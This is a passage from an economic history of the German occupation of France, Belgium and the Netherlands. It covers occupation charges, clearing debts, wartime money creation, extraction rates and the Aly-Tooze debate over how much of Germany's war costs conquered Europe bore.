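The occupation figures are approximate. The 1941 figure assumes that the higher charge began in November, and it would be up to 1 billion francs higher if Germany backdated the charge. The Treasury paid about 1 billion of the 1940 total in January 1941. The table omits the cost of billeting troops and the Reichskreditkassen notes that the National Bank took in, which were worth about 3.6 billion francs. The directors of the bank of issue used a broader count and put the whole burden at 31.1 billion francs by the end of 1941. The table gives 24.5 billion for the same period.

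Clearing made up almost half of the Belgian total but only about a fifth of the French one. In 1943 Germany took more from Belgium through clearing than through the occupation charge. Plisnier's long fight over the monthly charge achieved less than it seemed to, because Germany could make up the difference through the clearing account in Berlin. Some of the private bankers had warned him of this in late 1941, when he was planning to go to Berlin to ask for a reduction.

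Verhoeyen puts Germany's clearing debt to Belgium at the liberation at about 62 billion francs, but this figure covers all the countries that settled through Berlin, including France and the Netherlands. Germany itself owed 57.4 billion of it. Much of the rest also came from German business, such as army purchases for use in France. Goods made up about two-thirds of the total balance and services nearly all the remainder, mainly wages sent home by Belgians working abroad.

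Germany often ordered the bank to make payments without naming the recipient. The directors rightly suspected that some of the money went to collaborationist movements and to German buyers on the black market. In May 1942 the Germans agreed to limit these unexplained payments to 50 million francs a month. From then until December they averaged 467 million a month, or 56 percent of everything the bank paid out on German orders. Two of the directors, François Cracco and Robert Vandeputte, later told a commission of enquiry that the share was only about 7 percent in 1943 and 1944. The Germans had accepted tighter rules by then, but the two men were also defending their own conduct.

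Cracco made one serious attempt to slow the flow of money. From February 1943 the bank made 30 percent of its payments to exporters in certificates that they could not cash until the war ended. This kept new notes out of circulation and discouraged exports. But the rule exempted services and small orders. Coal mines, textile firms and steelworks also pleaded that they were short of cash. By April only 13.5 percent of the payments under the scheme had been in certificates. Berlin complained that Belgian deliveries were falling, and the bank cut the required share from 30 percent to 20 and then to 10.

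Belgian officials called their approach the "policy of the lesser evil", a phrase Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White used as the title of their chapter on Belgium in Scherner and White. The officials could delay payments and sometimes recover an improper one, but keeping the account in balance would have required stopping exports, which the German administration would not have allowed.

### The open Dutch border

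Early in the occupation of the Netherlands, as in France, the central bank had to exchange the German army's Reichskreditkassen notes, and the Treasury absorbed the loss, according to tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *Reichskredit-kassenscheine*. In July 1940 L.J.A. Trip, president of the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, obtained a promise that the army would stop issuing the notes. Trade went through clearing accounts at an official rate of about 0.75 guilders to the mark.

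On 1 April 1941, Seyss-Inquart's administration abolished currency controls between the Netherlands and Germany. Trip had resigned in protest, and Meinoud Rost van Tonningen, a Dutch Nazi, replaced him.

Suppose a German firm wanted a Dutch lorry priced at 7,500 guilders. After April 1941 it could bypass clearing and pay the manufacturer 10,000 RM directly. The manufacturer needed guilders for wages and materials, so he sold the marks to his bank. The bank also had little use for them and sold them to De Nederlandsche Bank, which had to buy them at the official rate. It created 7,500 guilders to do so and kept the 10,000 RM. The lorry went to Germany, leaving the Netherlands with more guilders and fewer goods to buy with them.

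De Nederlandsche Bank could have got rid of the marks only by selling them to Dutch importers of German goods, but wartime Germany had few goods to spare. The marks therefore piled up, and on paper the bank's reserves grew. According to a history on the site of the bullion dealer Holland Gold, which draws on Wim Vanthoor's book about the bank, this large holding also gave the bank more room to lend.

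The effect on the Dutch economy was much the same as that of an unpaid clearing debt. But Dutch officials could examine or delay transactions under clearing, and they lost that control once the border was open. The open border also let in buyers who would have had trouble with a clearing office. A German could now bring marks to Amsterdam and spend them on shares or furniture without asking any Dutch authority.

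The Belgians knew they might be next. In late 1941 the directors of the National Bank considered what would happen if they stopped printing notes. They unanimously rejected the option of asking the German administration to make the Reichsmark legal tender in Belgium. Their papers on the subject include two memoranda on Dutch finances.

A Dutch total that combines mark holdings with occupation costs needs more care than the Belgian one. The bank's marks came from exports, German shoppers and German investors, so they include more than trade debt. The Dutch also had to pay for the war in the east, on top of the cost of the troops in their own country. The usual figure is 50 million RM a month, backdated to July 1941, or about 450 million guilders a year. The administration presented this as a voluntary contribution to the fight against Bolshevism. Belgium helped pay for the same campaign through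 clearing, which at least gave it a claim on Germany, though it never collected the money.

### The British estimate

Around the end of 1940 Richard Austen Butler, a junior minister at the Foreign Office, told the House of Commons what the occupied countries were paying each year for the German armies stationed there. Time reported his figures as $352.5 million for Belgium and $253.8 million for the Netherlands. Butler's figures came from published German reports, except the Dutch one, which he said should be treated with reserve. At $4.70 to the pound, both amounts convert to whole millions, so the original figures were probably £75 million and £54 million.

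Butler's estimate for Belgium comes to about 9.2 billion francs a year at the official rate of 123 francs to the pound. Belgium paid roughly 12 billion in occupation costs in 1941 and 18 billion in each of the next two years. With clearing included, the burden in 1943 was almost 40 billion, more than four times Butler's estimate.

The estimate was reasonable for its date. Germany's first demand was for 3 billion francs, and the next fell due about four months later, a rate of 9 billion a year. Butler may have calculated it this way, since Germany had not yet fixed a monthly charge. He also counted only the upkeep of troops. The clearing debt was less than a billion francs at the end of 1940, and few people outside the banks had reason to notice it.

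The Dutch estimate was about 400 million guilders a year at the pre-invasion exchange rate. The Dutch contribution to the war in the east later exceeded that amount, not counting what the Dutch paid for the occupying troops in their own country.

### Taxes, debt and new money

Taxes covered 63 percent of Belgian government spending in 1938, 37 percent in 1940 and 29 percent in 1943. The state raised new taxes in the first winter of the occupation, but it could not tax the black market, where much of the wartime profit was made. In September 1940 Plisnier also offered the public a ten-year loan of 3 billion francs at 4 percent, but investors took less than half of it.

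The private banks were more willing. Few businesses wanted to borrow, deposits were growing, and by the autumn of 1941 they held 12.7 billion francs in four-month Treasury certificates. The National Bank supplied the rest. In 1943 and 1944 taxes paid for about 29 percent of state spending, loans for 34 percent and advances from the National Bank for 37 percent. The French shares over the whole occupation were almost identical, even though Vichy did far more to make people hold its bonds. The Belgian shares leave out most of the clearing, which the bank of issue financed separately with the National Bank's notes, so Belgium relied more heavily on new money than these shares indicate.

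One legal obstacle was that the National Bank had to hold gold worth at least 40 percent of its notes and other immediate liabilities. By November 1941 the proportion had fallen to about 45 percent. Only Plisnier could suspend the rule by Belgian decree. He refused, partly because he feared for people on fixed wages and pensions and partly because he hoped to trade his consent for lower occupation costs. The bank's directors pressed him to give in because they did not want a second currency in circulation. Plisnier won no concessions from Germany, and he and the directors eventually agreed to obey a German order, which Falkenhausen issued in March 1942.

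Between May 1940 and early October 1944, the value of the National Bank's notes rose from 29.8 billion to 99.2 billion francs. The Belgian money supply, which also included coins and bank deposits, roughly tripled, from 51 billion to 156 billion. Official prices rose little, but a basket of essentials bought partly on the black market cost more than nine times as much in August 1944 as in April 1940. According to the NBB Museum, a kilogram of coffee rose from just under 20 francs in 1939 to over 2,000. These prices rose far more than the money supply because there was so little left to buy.

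The Dutch also combined taxes with new money. The occupation administration introduced a wage tax in 1941 and a corporation tax in 1942, while the central bank kept issuing guilders to buy marks. According to Van der Wee and Verbreyt, banknote circulation grew by 346 percent in Belgium, 389 percent in the Netherlands, 498 percent in France and 618 percent in Germany between January 1938 and May 1944. Belgian circulation grew only a little more slowly than Dutch circulation, despite the arguments in Brussels over individual payments. However, the comparison starts before the war and leaves out bank deposits, so it cannot isolate the effect of the open border.

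Both countries removed the excess money by decree. In October 1944 the Belgian finance minister, Camille Gutt, cancelled all notes of 100 francs or more. Each person could exchange 2,000 francs for new notes, and the state blocked the rest along with most bank deposits. This cut the money supply from 165 billion francs to 57 billion, close to its level before the invasion. The Dutch did the same a year later. *Action In Holland*, a newspaper article of September 1945, reports that 2.7 billion guilders in notes became worthless in one day, leaving each person with 10 guilders to last a week until the new notes appeared.

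Gutt's measure was partly a way of deciding which Belgians would pay for the occupation. The government gradually released 40 percent of the money still blocked after the first exemptions. In 1945 it turned the other 60 percent into a compulsory loan to itself at 3.5 percent interest, and it finished repaying the loan in 1971.

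## How large a share of output and of Germany's war bill

In 1943 France paid Germany 273.6 billion francs, and French national output that year was officially 493 billion. The extraction rate, the payment as a share of the same year's output, was therefore 55.5 percent. Occhino and colleagues, who publish both figures, also say that France transferred "over a quarter of annual GDP". The two statements are compatible because the rate depends heavily on which output figure is used as the denominator.

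### French payments as a share of output

Occhino and colleagues divide Alan Milward's payment series by output estimates that Carré, Dubois and Malinvaud published in 1972. Milward's series includes billeting and clearing as well as the occupation charge. The "Paid" column repeats their calculation. The "Used" column replaces what France paid into the occupation account with what Germany spent from it, according to Hemmen's final report. The last column compares the payments with French output in 1939, after removing inflation of 20 percent a year.

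| Year | Official output (billion francs) | Paid (share of that year's output) | Used (share of that year's output) | Paid (share of 1939 output, 1939 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 419 | 19.5% | 7.9% | 16% |
| 1941 | 392 | 36.8% | 32.4% | 23% |
| 1942 | 424 | 37.0% | 50.1% | 21% |
| 1943 | 493 | 55.5% | 54.8% | 30% |
| 1944 | 739 | 27.9% | 29.0% | 19% |
| All five years | 2,467 | 35.0% | 34.7% | 109% of one year |

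Using 20 percent simplifies the official range of 17 to 24 percent, but the resulting real total is within about 1 percent of the 479 billion francs that Occhino and colleagues calculated.

The low rates for 1940 and 1944 are misleading because France paid for only part of each year. The armistice took effect on 25 June 1940, which left about 190 days. If output was spread evenly over the year, the 1940 payments were about 38 percent of what France produced in those days. The same calculation for the eight months to the end of August 1944 gives about 42 percent. Both figures are probably too low, since French production fell after the defeat in 1940 and prices kept rising after the liberation in 1944.

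Measured by payments, German pressure on France was steady in 1941 and 1942 and then jumped in 1943. The jump mostly reflects timing, because in 1942 Germany also spent most of the francs it had left over from 1941. It used about a third of French output in 1941, half in 1942 and 55 percent in 1943. Its spending in francs rose 27 percent between 1942 and 1943, mostly because of inflation, so raising the daily charge in December 1942 gained Germany less than the payments suggest.

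These rates also leave out booty, most of which Germany took in 1940, so the rate for that year badly understates the loss. However, much of the booty came from existing stocks rather than new production.

### Why the same payment can be 55 percent or 30

France's 1943 output of 493 billion francs was worth about 238 billion at 1939 prices. Output in 1939 was 433 billion, so by the official figures French production had fallen by 45 percent. Germany took more than half of this reduced output, equal to about 30 percent of what France had produced before the war. Using the lowest and highest official inflation rates instead of 20 percent puts this share of prewar output between 27 and 34 percent.

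Occhino and colleagues do not explain their "over a quarter", but they probably averaged their real total over the length of the occupation. That total is 111 percent of one prewar year's output, or about 27 percent a year over four years and two months. The occupation account alone, without clearing, gives almost the same figure, because 631.9 billion francs is 26 percent of official output over the five calendar years.

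Current output mattered more to the French, because they had to live on what Germany left of it. A conqueror has more reason to use prewar output, because it measures the economy he captured, and any decline under occupation is part of the result of conquest.

This choice affects Liberman's claim that a captured economy is worth about half as much to the conqueror as a domestic economy of the same size. Germany devoted 60 percent of its own output to the war at the peak, according to Davie's *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy*. France appears nearly as useful to Germany as German territory of the same economic size if the French rate is 55 percent, but only half as useful, as Liberman estimates, if it is 30 percent. The lower rate is the fairer comparison because German output had not collapsed as French output had. Neither French rate subtracts what the occupation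 cost Germany.

### How far to trust the rates

Hidden production makes the official extraction rate too high. Suppose French farmers hid 20 to 25 percent of their output, as Dutch farmers did by the estimate quoted earlier, and farming made up a third of the economy. French output in 1943 would then rise from 493 billion francs to between 534 and 548 billion, and the extraction rate would fall from 55.5 percent to 50 or 51. If the whole economy hid the same share, the rate would be 42 to 44 percent. Industrial goods such as steel are harder to hide than food, so the true rate is probably closer to 50. These calculations value hidden goods at official prices, and using black-market prices would lower the rate further.

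The official figures seem incomplete. By these figures, after the payments to Germany, the French had only about a quarter of their 1939 output left in 1943 for all private consumption, investment and government. A fall of three-quarters is difficult to believe, even though life was hard. The French were also using up stocks and wearing out machinery, which would explain part of the gap.

Official prices do little to distort the ratio of payments to output if both are in francs of the same year. The exception is Germany's black-market purchases, where its francs bought fewer goods than at official prices. Comparisons with 1939 are distorted more. If prices really rose by 30 percent a year, the 1943 payment was only 22 percent of prewar output.

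The imposed exchange rate of 20 francs to the mark distorts totals in marks but does not affect comparisons made entirely in francs. At that rate, the 862.5 billion francs that France paid come to 43 billion RM. Adjusted for inflation, the payments total 479 billion francs, or 37 to 39 billion RM at Milward's fair rate for 1939 of about 12.3 to 13 francs to the mark. The effects of the overvalued mark and French inflation therefore nearly cancel out over the whole period.

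Some of the money fed German troops in France. A loaf that a German soldier ate in Rouen was as much a loss to France as one sent to Berlin, so it belongs in the extraction rate. But it helped Germany only if the soldier would otherwise have eaten German bread. The French economic institute estimated that a justified occupation charge would have been at most 74.5 billion francs, which gives some idea of the amount. Subtracting that sum lowers the average rate for the five years from 35 percent to 32 percent. Much of the rest had nothing to do with occupying France. Scherner and White cite work by Marcel Boldorf and Scherner showing that a considerable share of the French payments went to the war in the east.

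Payments also bought things that France had not produced that year, such as shares in foreign companies. These purchases count towards the transfer, but including them exaggerates its share of current production. Allowing for all these errors, a reasonable estimate is that Germany took between two-fifths and half of French output in 1943, and about three-tenths over the whole occupation.

### Belgium and the Netherlands

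According to Occhino and colleagues, Liberman found that Germany drew income from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway at higher rates than from France. France still supplied about half of what Germany took from occupied western Europe because its economy was so much larger. Its share had been higher early in the occupation. In British figures published by Time, France owed $3.9 billion, or 79 percent, of the $4.9 billion yearly bill for army upkeep in five countries.

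Belgium paid about 122.9 billion Belgian francs, or 9.8 billion RM, through the occupation charge and clearing. That is about 1,180 RM for each of its little over 8 million people, compared with roughly 1,080 RM for each of some 40 million French. But Germany had overvalued the mark more heavily against the French franc than against the Belgian. At fairer rates of 10 Belgian francs and 13.3 French francs to the mark, the French payment per head is about a tenth larger than the Belgian. If output per head was similar in the two countries, the shares of output that Germany took from them cannot have been very different.

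The trend in Belgium's extraction rate is clearer than its level. The payments more than doubled, from 18.3 billion francs in 1941 to 39.8 billion in 1943, while official prices rose little. Output could hardly have doubled too in an economy short of coal and raw materials, so the extraction rate must have risen steeply.

Dutch payments are harder to turn into a rate because the central bank's marks came from more than trade, but deliveries of goods can also be measured. Scherner and White report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. This gives some support for reducing the French rate of 55 percent, though it covers only industry. Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Scherner and White attribute the difference to politics, since Denmark also had an advanced economy.

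### Comparison with earlier reparations

France had also paid indemnities after its defeats in 1815 and 1871. Occhino and colleagues compare Vichy's payments to Germany with those indemnities and with the reparations demanded from Germany after the First World War. They measure each total against one year's output of the defeated country, using France's 1939 output for the Vichy payments.

| Payment | Share of one year's output | Yearly cost if borrowed abroad (share of output) |
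|---|---|---|
| France, 1815–1819 | 18–21% | 1.2–1.4% |
| France, 1871 | 25% | 0.7% |
| Germany, 1923–1931 | 83% | 2.5% |
| Vichy France, 1940–1944 | 111% | 2.6% |

The last column shows the share of output the defeated country would pay each year if it borrowed the whole sum abroad and paid just enough to stop the debt growing faster than its economy. That share is (r − n)D / ((1 + n)Y), where D is the debt, Y is yearly output, r is the interest rate and n is the growth rate. For Vichy, Occhino and colleagues assume interest of 4.4 percent and growth of 2 percent, which gives 0.024 × 1.11 / 1.02, or 2.6 percent.

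France borrowed abroad to cover part of the indemnities it owed after 1815 and 1871, and it paid them off early. Vichy could not borrow abroad, and it gave up an average of about 35 percent of official output a year over the five years, more than ten times the annual cost of a long-term foreign loan. It also never knew the final bill, because Hitler refused to consider a peace treaty until the war was over.

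The table's German figure covers only 50 billion of the 132 billion gold marks that the Allies set as reparations in May 1921. The full sum was about 220 percent of a year's output by the same measure, twice the French figure. But the Allies divided the debt into three classes of bonds, and the table leaves out the third, which most experts believed the Allies would never issue. Germany borrowed more from abroad than it paid, so on balance it gained resources during the 1920s, and it then defaulted even on the first two classes. When Hemmen defended the occupation charge by pointing to Versailles, he was comparing money that France would have to hand over with a debt that Germany had largely escaped.

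A figure higher than 111 percent is defensible for France, because the 111 percent uses a year of relatively high employment and leaves out the booty. Adding the non-military part of Milward's estimate, about 102 billion francs at 1938 prices, would raise the figure by more than 20 percentage points. But if prices rose faster than the official index, the real payments were smaller.

Occhino and colleagues estimate that France spent 251 percent of one year's prewar output on the First World War, partly with money borrowed abroad. Germany thus obtained from France a little less than half of what the French had spent defending themselves a generation earlier. This is again close to Liberman's estimate of one half, though the two wars differed in so many ways that the agreement may be a coincidence.

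### The share of Germany's war costs

Milward estimated in 1970 that the revenue Germany drew from all the occupied countries during the war equalled 40 percent of what it raised through its own taxes. France provided 42 percent of this revenue, or about 17 marks for every 100 that Germans paid in tax. The 40 percent is a ratio to German taxes, not a share of the total cost of the war, which Germany also financed by borrowing heavily from its own savers and banks.

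Earlier estimates had been far lower. In March 1944 the German finance ministry told the press that Germany had balanced its trade with the countries it occupied. Kurt Hunscha, an economist at the Dresdner Bank, extended the ministry's figures after the war, and Albert Speer's lawyers used them at Nuremberg to play down German exploitation. Davie calculates that, on these figures, western Europe's net contribution in 1942 was about 1 percent of German national product.

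Trade figures understated what Germany took from the occupied countries. Davie explains that they relied on exchange rates Germany had imposed and left out the army's own trade, which was free of tariffs and went unrecorded. They also left out everything that never entered Germany. When a French company poured concrete for the Atlantic Wall, the coastal defences against an Allied landing, France lost the cement and the labour, but German imports did not rise. Scherner and White think this is why most histories of the German war economy paid so little attention to the occupied countries, apart from the workers Germany took from them.

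Drawing on Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov's *Occupied Economies* (2012), Scherner and White put the contribution of funds from abroad much higher, at about a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. The value of foreign workers' labour, about 10 percent of war spending, is a separate estimate. If France provided 42 percent of these funds from abroad, as it did of Milward's total, it paid between a tenth and a seventh of Germany's war costs.

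Davie also cites a 1988 estimate by the economic historian Mark Harrison that the occupied countries contributed one-sixth. Harrison's figure is lower than the later estimates, probably because he was measuring something else. Scherner and White cite the same article for foreign resources as a share of Germany's national income. If Germany put 60 percent of its national product into the war and received the equivalent of another sixth of that product from abroad, the foreign share of the war effort would be about 22 percent, only slightly below the later range.

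### What counts as the war bill

In *Hitlers Volksstaat* (2005), published in English as *Hitler's Beneficiaries*, the German historian Götz Aly proposed a far higher share. He claimed that plunder, first of the Jews of Germany and Austria and then of the rest of Europe, covered 70 percent of the cost of Hitler's wars. By his account, German businesses and higher earners paid 20 percent, and ordinary Germans only 10 percent. Aly concluded that the regime had bought the loyalty of ordinary Germans with stolen wealth.

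The book caused a sensation in Germany, although Bähr (2005), in *Die Legende von der "Wohlfühldiktatur"* ("the legend of the feel-good dictatorship"), noted that hardly anyone had yet debated its economic claims. The economic historian Adam Tooze did so in the Berlin newspaper taz and returned to the dispute years later. In *Solicitous dictatorship*, Tooze wrote that Aly had reached his figure by treating war loans as though they placed no burden on the Germans who made them. Tooze put the foreign share at about 25 percent and noted that Klemann had since raised it to 28. By these estimates, Germans bore 72 to 75 percent of the war effort, rather than Aly's 30 percent.

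Aly replied on 15 March 2005 under a headline meaning "Not wrong, but calculated differently". According to the summary in taz, he maintained that his picture followed from using war revenues as the basis.

Aly and Tooze can get very different foreign shares from the same figures because Aly leaves out domestic loans, while Tooze counts everything Germany spent. Suppose a year of war costs 100 billion RM, and Germany gets 25 billion from abroad, raises 11 billion in taxes at home and borrows 64 billion from German savers and banks. The foreign share would be 69 percent by Aly's method, which divides the 25 billion by the 36 billion that wasn't borrowed, and 25 percent by Tooze's, which divides it by the full 100 billion.

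The difference is in who gives something up when a government borrows. A German who buys a war bond in 1943 hands over money he could have spent that year. The state uses it to buy a tank, and the steel and labour in the tank are no longer available for a house or a tram. If the state repays him in 1953, that year's taxpayers provide the money, but the steel and labour were already used in 1943. An individual can move spending from one year to another by borrowing from somebody else, but a whole country can do this only by borrowing from other countries.

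Tooze points out that Nazi officials understood this. Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, Hitler's finance minister, wrote in his memoirs that an army could be supplied only from existing stocks or current production, so borrowing could not shift the burden to the future. The argument depends on full employment, because a government that borrows to hire idle workers need not take them away from other work. Germany had reached full employment by the late 1930s.

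A war can still leave people poorer afterwards, because a country that builds tanks instead of houses will have fewer houses. But Germans would bear that loss, so it does not support Aly's argument.

In his exchange with Tooze, Aly also argued in his defence that the regime meant to make the conquered peoples repay the war loans, so German borrowing only postponed the burden until it could fall on them. This is partly right as an account of what some Germans hoped for. La Vie des idées (2013), reviewing Tooze's work, noted that large German companies had also taken on debts that only total victory and the exploitation of a subjugated Europe could have covered. But those payments never came, and even if they had, they would have compensated Germans later for goods they had already given up.

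Aly was also inconsistent, because he treated French loans differently from German ones. He counted the money that the French authorities advanced through clearing as an immediate burden on France, as Tooze acknowledges. That was correct, but the same reasoning applies to Germany. A Paris bank that bought Vichy's bonds and a Berlin bank that bought the Reich's both gave up purchasing power so that the German army could use it.

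Tooze's accounting is therefore the right one for determining who supplied the resources. Aly's 70 percent describes only where certain government receipts came from. Marginal Revolution's *Public choice and the Nazis* (2006), though generally favourable to Aly's book, noted that "war revenues" do not measure the real cost of the war. It also presented the 70 percent as a peak, not an average.

One of Tooze's supporting arguments is weaker. He writes that if an aggressor could expect to recover anything like 70 percent of the cost of conquest, war would pay for itself and the international order would be unstable. But an aggressor that recovered 70 percent would still bear the other 30 percent. An estimate also isn't wrong because its consequences are undesirable, and Liberman's point was that conquest can be more profitable than people would like it to be.

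Even after Tooze's correction, the foreign contribution is large. If foreigners provided 25 percent of the resources and Germans 75 percent, Germany could fight on a scale a third larger than its own resources allowed. With Klemann's figure of 28 percent, the scale was nearly two-fifths larger.

Aly's claims about how the regime treated German families are better supported. By his figures, the families of German soldiers had 72.8 percent of their peacetime household income, compared with 36.7 percent for American families and 38.1 percent for British ones. But the money could buy only what was in the shops. The historian Birthe Kundrus, whom Tooze quotes, found that the allowances gave families a sense of entitlement and encouraged wishes that the regime could not satisfy. A government can pay its citizens generously and still take most of the goods they would have bought, as long as rationing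 leads them to save the unspent money and lend it back to the state. Vichy tried to do much the same with its *politique de circuit*.

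## What procurement and labour records show

In 1942 and 1943 Colonel Josef Veltjens, who ran Germany's official purchases on the black markets of western Europe, spent 31.1 billion francs in France. At official French prices the money would have bought goods worth about 1.9 billion RM, but Veltjens got goods worth 318 million RM. The 31.1 billion francs therefore accurately measures what France paid but overstates what Germany received.

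Unspent balances, the imposed exchange rate and purchases that never entered Germany widen the gap between payments and goods, so historians have tried to count the goods, or at least work out what the money bought.

### What the francs bought

In 1944 the Forschungsstelle für Wehrwirtschaft, an economic research institute that worked for the German high command, valued everything the occupied countries had supplied up to the end of March that year. *Die besetzten Länder im Dienste der deutschen Kriegswirtschaft während des Zweiten Weltkriegs* (Buchheim 1986) reproduces the full report from a copy Buchheim found in American military government files. Buchheim considers the report's figures the best available because the researchers converted each kind of purchase at a suitable exchange rate, using five different rates for France alone. The table gives their results for the French occupation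 account.

| Period | Francs spent (billion) | Francs needed to buy one mark's worth of goods at official prices | The same on the black market | Real value of the goods (billion RM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 35.2 | 10 | – | 3.5 |
| 1941 | 101.7 | 13 | 53 | 7.5 |
| 1942 | 157.4 | 16 | 91 | 7.3 |
| 1943 | 196.0 | 20 | 167 | 7.6 |
| January–March 1944 | 45.5 | 20 | 167 | 2.0 |
| Total | 535.8 | | | 27.9 |

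German offices spent almost twice as many francs in 1943 as in 1941 but got about the same value in goods. The growth in what Germany took from France after 1941 came through clearing, which the table leaves out.

The rate of 10 francs to the mark for 1940 matches the one cited at Nuremberg, and the German army's own researchers had no reason to exaggerate the plunder. Germany's discount on goods bought at official French prices was therefore probably about half in 1940, more than Milward's currency rates suggest, and it had disappeared by 1943. The discount was smaller on imports through clearing, because Germany had agreed that French exporters could convert their prices at the prewar rate of 16.27 francs to the mark. At that rate, the 200,000-franc lorry cost a German importer about 12,300 RM instead of 10,000.

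Veltjens accounted for only a third of Germany's black-market spending in France. Soldiers' personal purchases made up 18 to 25 percent of the army's spending there in the later years, and the researchers assumed that half of this went to the black market. People also brought occupation notes into France from other occupied countries and spent them illegally. The researchers estimated that about 95 billion francs, or 18 percent of the total, went to the black market and bought 3 percent of the goods by value. They put the loss at 6.4 billion RM, but they seem to have included the army's other overpriced purchases on only one side of the calculation. Correcting for this reduces the loss to about 4.6 billion RM.

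With clearing included, the researchers valued the French contribution at 35.1 billion RM, the Dutch at 12.0 billion and the Belgian at 9.3 billion. Together, these contributions made up nearly two-thirds of the 85 to 90 billion they estimated for all the occupied countries. They amount to roughly 880 RM per person in France, 1,130 in Belgium and 1,340 in the Netherlands, which supports Liberman's finding that Germany drew on the two smaller countries at higher rates. Converting all the payments at fair rates for 1940 puts France slightly ahead of Belgium, but that method ignores the faster inflation in France.

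The researchers excluded most captured weapons from the valuation and could not separate the output of annexed territories, such as Lorraine's iron ore, from Germany's own. They added 7 to 12 billion RM for these and other gaps, an adjustment Buchheim calls unsatisfactory but unavoidable.

Buchheim calculated from the report that the occupied countries supplied about 13 percent of the goods available to Germany between 1940 and 1943. This is lower than most estimates of their share of the war effort, partly because the total includes goods that German civilians consumed. *Die deutsche Wirtschaft im Zweiten Weltkrieg*, a set of lecture notes by Pfister (2022), puts military spending at 49 to 71 percent of German output in those years. If the foreign goods all went into the war, they made up a little over a fifth of the resources Germany used to fight it. Buchheim thinks even such a share understates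 their importance, because foreign supplies relieved shortages that would have held back German production.

### Scherner's two reconstructions

The economic historian Jonas Scherner examined the goods themselves in two studies published in 2012. *Europas Beitrag zu Hitlers Krieg* covers displaced orders, which were contracts that German offices placed with firms in occupied countries. Counting these contracts captures goods that trade statistics missed, because German offices had to keep track of what they ordered even if the goods never left France.

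These deliveries were larger and lasted longer than previous scholars had believed. According to Scherner and White, countries under German occupation or influence produced or paid for about a quarter to a third of Germany's munitions and materials. This figure includes Germany's allies as well as conquered countries, and goods that foreigners paid for but did not make. If France, Belgium and the Netherlands accounted for two-thirds of it, as they did in the army's valuation, they contributed about a sixth to a fifth of Germany's munitions and materials. Their share was probably somewhat lower, because the army's total left out Germany's allies.

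Historians had tended to look for finished weapons, and so to overlook castings, engine parts, radios and uniforms. French and Dutch factories made few complete tanks, so a count of finished weapons supports Adam Tooze's view, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), that the occupied countries contributed to German arms production mainly by supplying conscripted workers. Such a count also leaves out civilian goods, which mattered because Germany had cut its own production of them. By Pfister's figures, the number of men making consumer goods for German civilians fell by 43 percent in the first year of the war.

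The other study, *Der deutsche Importboom während des Zweiten Weltkriegs*, re-estimates Germany's trade balance. Official figures omitted the army's trade, so Scherner rebuilt the totals and valued them at 1940 prices to remove the effect of inflation. Pfister reproduces the main results. In the table, the three columns for types of goods are Scherner's index of total imports multiplied by each type's share.

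| Year | All imports (1928 = 100) | Finished goods | Semi-finished goods | Food, raw materials and other | Trade balance (billion RM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 75 | 3 | 4 | 68 | +0.7 |
| 1940 | 91 | – | – | – | −2.6 |
| 1941 | 132 | 31 | 30 | 71 | −6.2 |
| 1942 | 145 | 44 | 36 | 65 | −7.2 |
| 1943 | 157 | 45 | 37 | 75 | −8.1 |

Germany's imports more than doubled between 1939 and 1943, and manufactured goods accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase. Before the war Germany had mostly imported food and raw materials and processed them itself. By 1943 more than half of its imports had already been processed abroad. About 70 percent of the finished goods were armaments, and 80 percent of the semi-finished goods went into German arms production. Pfister reports that France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy together supplied 60 percent of all imports. Germany paid for 40 percent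 of its imports with clearing debts and occupation money.

The deficits for 1940 to 1943 total 24 billion RM, although the German finance ministry had claimed that trade was in balance. Even Scherner's figure leaves out everything Germany used outside its borders.

Seventy percent of the wartime increase in imports had come by the end of 1941, before Albert Speer became munitions minister in February 1942. The older view, based on statistics compiled in Speer's ministry, was that German arms production hardly grew before his appointment. Some historians inferred that Hitler had avoided full mobilisation because he expected short wars, and others that the economy was badly run before Speer. Scherner and White think both explanations may need revising. Rolf Wagenführ, the ministry's chief statistician, hardly mentioned the occupied countries in his history of German war industry, so readers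 of his figures could easily underestimate how much the regime had at its disposal in 1941.

### Which industries worked for Germany

France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. Belgium's share was probably in the same range, since it had a similar level of income and, by the army's valuation, its contribution per head was between those of France and the Netherlands. These are averages, and the shares varied widely between industries.

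Germany took the most from aircraft manufacturers. According to *Working for the enemy*, a paper on the French aircraft companies, the industry's entire output between July 1940 and August 1944, 4,142 aircraft and 12,456 engines, went to Germany. These products made up half of all French arms sales to Germany, and the figures exclude repair and maintenance, which took up much of the companies' time. Both state-owned and private firms took part.

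Four thousand aircraft were few compared with the 65,000 that Germany built from 1942 to 1944 alone. But French factories produced three engines for every airframe, and some of these probably went as spares or into aircraft that Germany assembled itself. German manufacturers were also buying more of their components from other firms. At Junkers, bought-in parts rose from 56 percent of production costs in 1939 to 88 percent in 1943. The suppliers increasingly included firms in occupied and annexed territory, so a Junkers bomber counted as German production could contain French parts.

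The car industry shows the same pattern. By the summer of 1943 Speer had given Volkswagen technical control of Peugeot. Germany wanted the French company's foundry, forge and press shop more than its cars, and Volkswagen planned for Peugeot to make tank tracks, wheels and torsion bars, along with aircraft engine parts and cowlings.

Statistics for basic materials combine all the occupied countries, including those in the east. *Die Bedeutung der besetzten Gebiete für die Rohstoffproduktion 1943* (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, 2015) reproduces Wagenführ's monthly averages, some of which appear below.

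| Product, 1943 | Greater Germany (thousand tonnes a month) | Occupied countries (thousand tonnes a month) | Occupied share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 23,200 | 6,400 | 22% |
| Iron ore | 910 | 437 | 32% |
| Crude steel | 2,550 | 337 | 12% |
| Aluminium | 20.8 | 9.7 | 32% |
| Heavy leather | 17.4 | 5.0 | 22% |
| Flax | 5.7 | 4.8 | 46% |
| Rayon | 8.0 | 8.6 | 52% |

The production figures show where Germany depended on conquest, although some of the output stayed in the occupied countries. These countries made more rayon than Germany did, and almost as much flax. They produced about a third of the aluminium, the main material in aircraft, and France also had the bauxite to make more.

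The occupied countries mined a third of the iron ore but made only an eighth of the steel. This was partly because some of the ore went to German furnaces, where it was more useful to the arms industry. The western steelworks also did not have enough coal, which steelmaking needs in large quantities.

### Why imports of manufactured goods levelled off
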